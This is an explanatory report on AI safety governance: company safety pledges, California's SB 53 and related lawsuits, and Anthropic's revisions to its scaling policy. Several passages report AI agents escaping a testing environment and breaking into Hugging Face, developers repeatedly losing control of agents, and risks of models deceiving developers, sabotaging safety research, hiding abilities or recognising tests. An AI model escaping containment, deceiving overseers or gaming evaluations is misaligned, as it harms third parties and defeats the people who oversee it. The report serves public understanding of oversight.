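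Gaps in oversight are wide in biology, where a fairly small AI model might help someone make a pathogen or a toxin. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports that neither universities nor companies face any binding requirement or standard framework for reducing the misuse of biological AI models. It cites an analysis of more than 1,100 models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards. The federal ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research does not cover most purely computational work. A condition on grants could help here, because university scientists build many biological AI models and depend on outside money.

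### How much frontier work grant conditions can reach

Academic grant conditions can probably cover almost none of the training of the most powerful general-purpose models. Nobody seems to have measured the share, but frontier labs do not depend on grants, which are far smaller than the sums involved in that training. Stanford HAI's larger grants offer up to $500,000 in the first year and up to $2 million over the next two, according to its *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*. In November 2026, seven teams shared $3.5 million. That month Stanford HAI also reported that investment in AI had passed $1 trillion. The $67 million that had gone through the ethics review by late 2024 is less than 0.01% of that total, though the total includes much besides research.

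Grant conditions can still apply to academics whose methods the labs later adopt. But reviewers cannot easily judge the danger of a general method from a three-page proposal, and a lab that adopts the method does not have to keep the promises the inventors made to a university panel.

Companies could make resources other than grants conditional on a similar review. Bernstein and colleagues suggest permission to hire staff or interns, and at a frontier lab the obvious equivalent would be computing time. If managers refused to start a large training run until a panel had cleared it, the panel would have a say earlier than under a safety framework that applies only once a model exists. There is some precedent in the industry, as Microsoft has reviewed its own research for wider social effects since 2013. But reviewers inside a company would be judging work on which their employer's income, and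 perhaps the value of their own shares, depended, whereas Stanford's panel had little to lose if a project stopped.

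## AI companies' safety pledges and California's SB 53

Since frontier AI labs do not depend on grants, governments first asked them for promises. In July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Companies made further promises at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. In January 2026 a California law, SB 53, began requiring the largest developers to follow their own safety policies.

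### What the companies promised

The White House signatories promised to have staff and outsiders test new models for dangerous abilities, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The other five commitments were to reward people who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated content, publish each model's abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

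The July text applied only to models more powerful than the industry's current best, so a company slightly behind its rivals could launch a new model that the text didn't cover. For the September signatories, the White House changed the test to whether a model was more powerful than the company's own best. But nobody was responsible for checking whether companies complied. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, call this a key design flaw, since the public had no way to learn what the companies did afterward.

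In Seoul each company agreed to publish a safety framework that set limits on risk and stated what it would do when a model approached those limits. If nothing could keep the risk below the limit, the company would not develop or deploy the model. However, each company chose its own limits and judged for itself whether it had reached them, and the agreement set no penalties. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft consisting largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version six months after the deadline. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these policies.

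Each company also defines for itself what counts as dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues split the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on their original wording, and looked for evidence that the 16 signatories had met them. They accepted only documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

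The scores for protecting model weights were especially low, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together earned about 8 of the 48 available points (three indicators for each of the 16 companies). Some of the eleven may have had poor security, but companies also have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves. Others hardly trained models of their own, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models.

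Wang and colleagues did not measure what the companies did before they signed. Several indicators, such as advancing AI safety research, describe things the leading labs were doing anyway. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether the pledges changed the companies' behaviour. It recommends asking future signatories to report what they changed.

The frameworks that followed the Seoul summit scored lower, though against a harder standard. Researchers assessed twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Low scores are unsurprising for a new industry, since the older ones have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most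 companies could have promised much more without inventing new practices. The researchers also found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using published material, safety test results, and a survey that five of the companies answered. On a scale from A+ to F, no company earned more than a C+ overall.

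| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The graders were the AI researchers Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng, the governance scholar Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones private. The graders know the field well, but several of them and the institute have publicly called for much stricter limits on AI. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised.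 The index therefore partly measures agreement with its publisher, although this indicator alone cannot explain the large gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

The panel also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous.

### Disclosure and conduct

Wang and colleagues' study scored companies on what they published, so a careless company could have outscored a careful one by publishing more precautions, even ones it did not take. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They may have been the most careful companies, or they may have had the most staff to write reports.

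OpenAI had the highest score in that study, and the *AI Safety Index*, which used evidence up to June 3, 2026, ranked it first for risk assessment. In July, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Neither score had indicated that OpenAI could not contain the models it was testing, though the company may still have published more and tested more widely than its rivals.

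An inspector could measure a company's conduct by establishing when a model crossed each threshold in the company's framework and checking whether the promised safeguard was working by the time the model was released. This would require access to internal records. Without that access, outsiders can check only promises about something public.

xAI made one such promise in August 2025. Its framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a public test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, which could reflect a real improvement or training aimed at passing the test.

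Counting accidents would also help, but it could penalise honest companies, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that does not look.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, carry it out, and review it every year. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than in OpenAI's framework.

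These developers must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The California State Senate said in a press release that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments".

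A developer does not need the state's approval for its framework and can revise it. If the developer breaks its framework, misleads the public about compliance or fails to report an incident, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Members of the public cannot sue under the law, though employees can if their employer punishes them for raising a concern.

No inspector routinely checks whether a company has kept its pledges. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small relative to these companies' revenue. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or $1 million in under half an hour. A long series of violations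 would cost more, and a company might fear the publicity of a trial more than the fine.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test came within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The framework has special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without these safeguards, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

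OpenAI denied it, calling its framework's wording "ambiguous" and saying the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and its internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

This reading makes some sense, because a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to cause harm on its own. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the field in completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. According to Gallagher, neither did two other AI commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and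 Steven Adler.

OpenAI could have settled the matter by changing the framework before the release. Instead, it explained its reading only when the model came out, in effect deciding what its promise had meant once the promise became burdensome. Even if the reading was correct, nobody outside the company had the authority to confirm it in advance.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have taken public action over GPT-5.3-Codex, so no court has decided what the framework required. The office may have investigated privately and found no breach, or decided that a case about an ambiguous sentence was too hard to win. After the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

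### Whether the law rewards vague promises

A law that binds companies to their own promises seems to give them a reason to word those promises vaguely, because a court can more easily tell when a company has broken a precise one. The dates on which companies changed their frameworks offer a rough test of this argument.

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy matched dangerous capabilities with specific safeguards. Just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards. Anthropic could then loosen the voluntary policy without changing its obligations under SB 53, and in February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause.

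The law cannot fully explain that withdrawal, because the promise was not in the legal document and Anthropic's chief scientist blamed competition. The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024, before SB 53 existed, that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. xAI also found a way around its honesty limit months before the law took effect.

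Google had a similar dispute after SB 53 came into force. Its framework promises a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This loose wording was already in the framework before anyone could sue over it. On February 12, 2026, Google released a version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that evaluations of the older model applied, and later said it had also run further tests before the launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

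Some revisions made the frameworks stronger. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller ones as American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind added sections on manipulation, on models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and on risks from internal use. But the institute's panel criticized the frameworks for missing numerical thresholds and unclear authority to stop a release. Fuller frameworks with these gaps are consistent with companies wanting to look thorough while avoiding lawsuits.

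Critics who argue that the law encourages vague promises often also complain that its $1 million fine is trivial, but the second claim weakens the first. Suppose a precise promise has a 20% chance of becoming too burdensome to keep, and the state would detect and win half of such cases. The expected fine is then $100,000, hardly enough to make a company with billions in revenue rewrite its policy. If the law does encourage vagueness, the cause is more likely fear of bad publicity, of having to hand over internal documents, or of other lawsuits that use the framework as evidence.

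The revisions show that companies were making vague promises before SB 53 and that competition was already weakening the precise ones. The law probably gave companies another reason to keep their detailed promises out of the binding text, but Anthropic is the only clear example.

One remedy would be to have someone other than the companies write the minimum standard. Gallagher points to accounting as a comparison, where an expert non-profit body under a federal regulator writes the rules that American companies must follow. The policy analyst Dean Ball sees a possible strength in the fact that SB 53 doesn't prescribe specific safeguards, because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to know which are best. That is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but a weaker reason to let each company define its own duty, since an expert body could update its standards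 as the technology changed.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

OpenAI had opposed the bill. In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) argued that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer. But on July 15, 2026, its head of global affairs welcomed the laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a national baseline, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). This was six days before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot fully explain the change of position.

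A month after the announcement, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by "requiring monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", in a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. It also asked for stronger protections to stop models from evading a developer's own security controls.

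The request addressed a gap in the reporting rules. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so hacking a company's servers would not qualify on that basis. The attack might still have counted under another rule, which covers models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring, but that rule excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. A developer could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents and arguably not have to tell the state.

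OpenAI also had commercial reasons to ask for more regulation. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, said that the new duties would burden smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). SB 53's framework duty does not apply to companies with revenues below $500 million, so the smallest start-ups would be exempt unless lawmakers also lowered that limit. OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If so, it had a strong interest in making its large rivals bear the same costs. That does not make the proposal bad, since a common rule is the usual answer when no competitor wants to slow down alone.

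Under the proposed monitoring, the company would still monitor itself. But in September, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, according to Forkast (2026), including one on independent risk assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. Both would involve people outside the company, which SB 53 does not require.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only days later, when Hugging Face told the company. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping, and that the company acknowledged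 losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims in Bonta's case, neither based on SB 53's penalties. One is for public nuisance, and the other is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it tested its models securely and under close watch. If a court agrees, a company's public statements about safety could bind it even without a law on safety frameworks. That would make voluntary pledges more enforceable than they look and give companies another reason to word them cautiously.

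The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, much less than SB 53's maximum. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would total $400,000, but other ways of counting could produce a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it is seeking a court order to change how the company works, which could restrain OpenAI much more than the fine.

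OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the attack. Bonta's office says it still does not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

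Private groups have taken a similar route. SB 53 gives them no right to sue, but in November 2026 four organisations brought a case under the Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and later reports of AI agents acting outside their developers' control. The organisations are seeking a court order instead of damages.

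### Enforcement in Europe and New York

The European Union gives its regulator more power than California does. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, whatever they have promised. A company can show how it complies by signing a code of practice, which includes writing and following a safety framework, but a company that refuses to sign still has the legal duty. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order companies to withdraw them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

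A vague framework protects a company less under such a system, because the regulator can ask whether the company controlled the risk as well as whether it followed the framework. The Commission still needs enough skilled staff to judge the answers.

New York's RAISE Act is closer to SB 53. Both laws require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and both leave lawsuits to the state attorney general. The RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and creates a state office to oversee them. It is due to take effect in January 2027, so New York has no enforcement record yet to compare with California's under SB 53.

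## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a safety framework, which included a promise to stop training new models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, apparently without ever stopping a training run because of it. Anthropic has published every version of the policy, so outsiders can see when each requirement changed and how close it was to taking effect.

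### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but could not yet help much with a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks did, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

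Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a model's level. The company called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

Anthropic would test its models every three months and each time a model's effective compute (a measure that accounts for better methods as well as computing power) grew fourfold. It designed the tests to raise an alarm while a model's effective compute would still have to grow about sixfold before the model became dangerous, so that no model would pass the danger point between tests. If a test raised the alarm and the security measures for the next level were not ready, training had to stop. Anthropic could resume if it concluded that the test had been too cautious and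 wrote a better one. Otherwise it had to wait until it had defined the next level and put that level's security measures in place. If a model had already passed the danger point, the company would lock away the weights and consider deleting them.

A footnote said that Anthropic could not justify a catastrophic risk from its own models by pointing to the same risk from other companies' models. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless AI development. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions, but only after consulting governments.

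Everyone who could judge compliance or change the rules worked for the company or helped govern it, and nobody outside could order it to pause. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, had to make sure Anthropic carried out the policy. The officer reported every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors. The board could amend the policy after consulting the trust, but Anthropic had to publish any change before it took effect. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would have kept their existing models during one, so the company would not have lost all its income.

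### Requirements that changed as they came due

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It was stricter in that Anthropic would now treat a model as dangerous unless the company could show otherwise, but it was looser in other ways. If ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could now use temporary measures that kept the risk acceptable instead of pausing. Early signs that a model could copy itself would now lead to more tests instead of stricter safeguards.

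Anthropic also extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold safety margin. In its log of policy updates, it admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish that margin. It responded to both shortfalls by relaxing the requirements, although the delay was trivial and the company disclosed it voluntarily.

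Another, more important change in 2024 widened the emergency exception, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government for regulation. From October 2024, therefore, the promise to pause depended on what other companies did. Many people still believed it was unconditional, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

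Anthropic revised the policy twice in the two months before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards. On March 31, 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. The same revision added thresholds for more dangerous abilities but left the safeguards for ASL-4 largely undefined.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The earlier text had excused it only from stopping highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excused it from stopping any sophisticated insider. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic explained that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get around the safeguards by tricking the model than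 by stealing it. This reason is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was correcting a mistake or avoiding a breach unless they know whether it could have met the older standard in time.

The last example came just before the withdrawal. The policy required Anthropic to write a detailed case that a model's goals were not dangerous once the model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold. Anthropic still published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers, having promised such reports for its more capable models when it released Opus 4.5 a few months earlier.

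### What the policy caused

The best evidence that the policy restrained Anthropic is the ASL-3 safeguards. They include software that screens users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons, and security meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed better screening to comply with the policy. It also switched the safeguards on before it was sure its models had crossed the threshold, which took work that a laxer reading of the policy would have avoided.

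This is the company's own account. Some competitors introduced similar screening without the same policy, so Anthropic might have built something like it anyway, perhaps later or less thoroughly. The company also says it could meet the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost, so the episode does not show what it would have done if the safeguards had been very expensive or impossible.

Anthropic also credits the policy with influencing others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and by early 2026 eleven other companies had one. But the British government was already calling for such policies in 2023, and the companies at the Seoul summit promised to write them. Anthropic probably influenced the content of these frameworks more than the decision to adopt them.

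### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the company's former promises now appear only as recommendations to the industry.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
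|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | No training or deployment until Anthropic can keep the risk acceptable | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Theft of weights by states | Protection promised for more dangerous models | Protection recommended to the industry |
| Model able to replace an entry-level researcher | Written case that its goals are not dangerous | Threshold removed |
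| Reports | Capabilities and safeguards of particular models | Overall risk from all released models and some internal ones, every three to six months |
| Safety goals | No public roadmap | Public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Outside experts | Advice on Anthropic's assessments | Public review, required only in narrow circumstances |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them regardless of what its competitors do. It removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of dangers and dropped a promise to keep assessing whether its models could carry out serious cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note that it gave no reason for either change.

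The roadmap sets goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable, and the company grades its own progress. Some goals were easy to meet, such as launching unconventional research projects on security, which Anthropic had done by April. A harder one, which the company had been only moderately confident of meeting, was to find ways around its own biological safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for trying. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. So non-binding goals can produce real work, although this work made Anthropic's products safer without requiring it to hold any of them back.

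In the risk reports, Anthropic must estimate the danger its models pose and explain why the benefits justify it. It must admit when a model is seriously dangerous in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are no better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a series of claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and discusses how each might be wrong. It lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make their good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

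The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a report is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that competitors are creating the same risk anyway, the board and the trust must also approve it. They can therefore block a decision when Anthropic would be most tempted to excuse itself, but both are part of the company's own governance.

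Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress into one. The reviewers would see nearly everything, could not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and could publish their criticisms. In February 2026 none of Anthropic's models counted as highly capable, though the company was already running trial reviews.

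### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 still promises to delay the development and release of highly capable models in two cases. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has contained the risk. Anthropic will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

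Anthropic's third promise is that if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. Anthropic will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

Neither promise to delay applies in the situation that worries people most, in which several companies are about equally advanced and at least one is careless. Anthropic then has no lead to use for safety, and not all of its competitors are safe. Anthropic would also have to judge the evidence about its competitors, much of which they keep secret. The appendix acknowledges that the company will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

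### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April, it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the appendix did not require it. This described a freedom the company already had and created no new duty. Anthropic has since used that freedom. In November, it paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

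A second revision in April allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand an outside review of a risk report and required its approval for the choice of reviewers. In May the company rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The latest version appears to be 3.4, which took effect on July 8.

The most important change since February is to the definition of a highly capable model. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has dramatically sped up AI progress. In July, Anthropic made the second test harder to meet.

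Suppose AI advanced by 6 units a year before AI helped with the research, and still does with that help, but would now advance by only 3 without it. This would have met the main part of the test under the April wording, because progress is double what people could achieve alone. Under version 3.4, progress must also be double the fastest pace sustained without much help from AI, so it would have to reach 12 units a year. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that there is less reason to expect this when AI merely offsets a slowdown. That is reasonable, but the same definition determines when the promises to delay apply and when outside review is compulsory, so the change may postpone both.

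Version 3.4 also reduced how many employees must see the complete risk reports. In version 3.0, Anthropic had promised them to all staff with ordinary clearance, partly so that employees could object if the public version hid too much. It must now show them to at least 200 people, while other staff see a version with a few details removed. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons for the change. But it must now also disclose every redaction in the public version.

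### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what all AI companies do. It says that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told *Time* that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

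A lone pause could make the world less safe, but competition alone is not enough to make it so. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone still reduces the risk, though by much less than a common rule would. A lone pause would increase the risk only if the remaining competitors were markedly more careless than Anthropic, or if Anthropic's safety research were unusually valuable. Anthropic believes something like this, and it has an obvious interest in believing it. Anthropic also concedes in its new policy that the situation described there "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise in anticipation of a problem.

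The company's other reason is that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the danger was low, but these results were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but few people were persuaded when it was unclear whether a threshold had been crossed.

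Ambiguity also made the old promise harder to keep honestly. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold could force a pause, staff have a reason to conclude that it hasn't. Separating the assessment from the pause may make assessments more candid, but it also means that finding a model has crossed the threshold need not stop anything.

Anthropic adds that some of the higher requirements might be impossible for one company to meet alone. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that nobody could currently protect model weights from the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The company could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to satisfy, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

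### Whether the promise was ever a constraint

Critics reply that a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when the company would lose something by pausing, since any company will pause when it loses nothing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on and had made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future. He gave the company credit for admitting the change in advance. In a later post, he described the new policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time and readers must trust the company to act well.

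According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a member of Anthropic's board defended the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has himself tied to the mast because he expects the Sirens to tempt him and does not trust his later judgement. Critics wanted the promise for the same reason. But Anthropic's board could always withdraw the promise, so its force depended on how much withdrawing it would damage the company's reputation.

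The loss of trust can still restrain a company up to a point. Suppose the trust a company would lose by breaking a promise is worth $20 million to it. It will keep the promise if the safeguards cost $5 million, and break it if a pause would cost $100 million. Anthropic's record fits this pattern, since it built the ASL-3 safeguards at a cost it called reasonable and withdrew the promise before it faced the more expensive ones. The critics are therefore right that the promise offered little protection when a pause would matter most, but wrong if they mean it never changed anything.

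Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and came to view it more favourably. They consider the loss of the promise a real drawback because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown governments that a leading company took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk would have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

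Williams and Freund had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. In their view, the company could pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use its exception for careless competitors, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. Their list omits a more limited promise, such as a delay of fixed length, which would have set the company back much less than an open-ended pause. They do suggest other modest promises that Anthropic could have made alone, including minimum spending on its safety goals and board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. They also think that a company that blames competition for its retreat should campaign harder for regulation.

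Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed legal limits on the speed of AI development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Pause promises at other companies

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks partly support this finding. OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 barred it from developing a model further if the risk remained critical after safeguards. The April 2025 version still calls for a halt at the critical level until OpenAI has worked out what safeguards would be enough, but it also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a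 high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

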